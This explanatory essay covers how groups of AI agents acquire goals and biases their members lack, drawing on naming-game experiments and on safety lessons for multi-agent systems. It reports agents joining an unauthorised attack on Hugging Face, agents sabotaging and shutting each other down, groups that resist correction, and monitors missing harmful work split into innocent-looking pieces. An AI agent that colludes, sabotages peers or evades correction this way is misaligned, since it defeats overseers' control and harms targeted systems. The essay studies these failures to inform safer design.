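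### Agreement that the group has produced

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, argues that researchers lack a general theory of how the goals of a whole and its parts affect each other. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies or two countries. His group wants a "vertical game theory" for relations like the one between a company and its employees, where both count as agents and each can have goals about the other. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) calls such a theory a "critical missing piece" for AI safety.

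Some existing theories partly describe how a group and its members influence each other. Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences, for example by voting. But the result is usually a decision or a contract, which can't want anything, so it is hard to express in this theory what it means for a company to want more loyal employees. Models of markets allow the market and its traders to influence each other, but only in a few ways.

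In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a cult whose members approve of what they are doing and have almost exactly the same preferences as the cult. Comparing only the two sets of preferences would not reveal the problem, which is that the cult has gained its power to act by taking it from its members. A family that works well, by contrast, leaves its members better able to pursue their own aims.

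A developer could make the same mistake with a team of agents. The agents may all support what the team is doing because its aim is good, or because they have learned to go along with each other. The test proposed by Jørgensen and colleagues can show that a group acts as one agent, but none of their examples includes a group that reshapes its members' goals.

Kulveit also worries about companies and governments that gradually hand their work to AI. He thinks these organisations treat people well partly because they depend on them. An organisation could therefore keep pursuing its aims effectively, perhaps even more so than before, while having less reason to treat its former employees well.

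A commenter on the research group's announcement objected that aligning a single AI with its developers is far harder and more lethal than any problem between other parties. If that is right, a theory of groups won't keep anyone safe until the single-AI problem is solved. The group had already said that it expects the problems to affect each other strongly. Shen and colleagues' experiments give some support for working on both at once, because their agents behaved much better alone than in a team.

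### Successful agreement on a biased convention

Experiments with simple conventions show how a group can acquire a preference its members didn't start with. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that language models playing a naming game could all settle on the same word, and that the group could favour one word even when individual agents had no preference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) then varied the group's size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*.

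In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody tells it how many others are playing or asks it to seek general agreement. The researchers used four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and each group contained copies of only one model. They chose 11 pairs of words linked to social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

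Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated the games instead. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and used these probabilities in the simulations. Smaller experiments in which the models played directly gave closely matching results.

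They measured individual bias by an agent's choice before its first game, and collective bias by how often 1,000 simulated groups settled on each word. In groups of 24, three things happened:

- The group could strengthen a preference. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more often still.
- It could create one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
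- It could reverse one. Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that mostly settled on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, but in groups where every agent ran the same model, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

An agent can be neutral before its first game and still react unevenly to what happens next. Suppose two agents each start with a 50% chance of saying "African", keep any word that matches, and lean 60% towards "African" after a mismatch. They match on each word a quarter of the time in the first round. In the other half of cases they play again, and from then on "African" wins

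0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%

of the time. Overall the pair settles on "African" about 60% of the time. A test of either agent before the game would have found no bias at all.

A chance early run of one word can decide the result in a small group, but in a larger group such accidents average out and the uneven reactions decide it. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% as group size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

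Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". In almost every other case the agents coordinated successfully, which made the bias universal within the group.

Choosing one word over another in a game harms nobody, and Flint and colleagues exaggerate when they call it "misalignment". The models are also old, and real teams have more than two options and longer memories. But the same process could matter if agents that screen job applications gradually agreed on what counts as a good candidate. A developer who tested one agent, or even five together, might not see the preference that a thousand would adopt.

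### What to test in a group

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face while they were being tested. Anderson draws a general lesson from this, that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can be impossible to correct as a group. He thinks the group probably made its members' failures worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the agents that joined may already have been misbehaving.

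Anderson accepts that a test of one agent might, in theory, bring out the same bad behaviour. Such a test still couldn't show how the behaviour would spread through a large group or what the group could do. The naming games suggest that developers should also test groups of several sizes. Similarly, monitoring software that checks each agent's work separately can miss a harmful project if every piece of it looks innocent.

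Anderson also points out that many copies of a model can go wrong at once, without any long-term plan, if they meet the same unusual situation and react badly to it. This weakens a common argument developers make for a model's safety, which is that current models don't secretly pursue the same harmful goal from one situation to the next. The problem is again shared mistakes among copies, and he recommends that monitors run on a different family of models.

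More speculatively, Anderson expects groups that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than typical agents do. Agents have more reason to recruit others for an ambitious goal, since they can often achieve a modest one alone. He calls the evidence from July mixed, because those agents kept to a fairly narrow goal.

### When poor coordination is the greater danger

The risk of collusion does not justify making agents worse at working together. Anderson warns that groups can fail in other ways. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic told agents working on the same code to each convert it to a different programming language. The agents tried to shut each other down, and often escalated to sabotage. Agents with identical goals can also do harm. In a simulation by Hammond and colleagues, drivers blocked an emergency vehicle because they followed different rules.

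Whether better coordination helps depends on how likely the group is to have a bad aim and how much damage it could do. Let p be the probability that the group is pursuing something unacceptable. Suppose that better coordination adds a benefit B if the aim is good and an extra harm H if it is bad. It is then worth having, on average, if

(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B / (B + H).

If the possible harm equals the benefit, coordination is worth having as long as the aim is more likely to be good than bad. If the possible harm is 99 times the benefit, coordination is worth having only if the chance of a bad aim is below 1%. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough.

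For most teams today, poor coordination is probably the greater worry. People choose the task, the agents can change only a few files, and somebody can test the result before anyone relies on it. A sepsis team with these limits is much more likely to hurt patients because its modules don't work together than because the team has acquired its own goal. The risk from a team's own goal grows when agents have wide access to other systems, act faster than people can intervene, or work in numbers too large for anyone to follow what they are doing. Limiting their access reduces H while keeping much of the benefit of teamwork.

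Coordination is also harmful wherever safety depends on agents being independent. A reviewer that negotiates its verdict with the coder is no longer a check, and neither is a monitor that sides with the agents it watches. So a developer may want to let coders talk freely about how their modules fit together, but keep a reviewer in the same system from talking to them until it has given its verdict.
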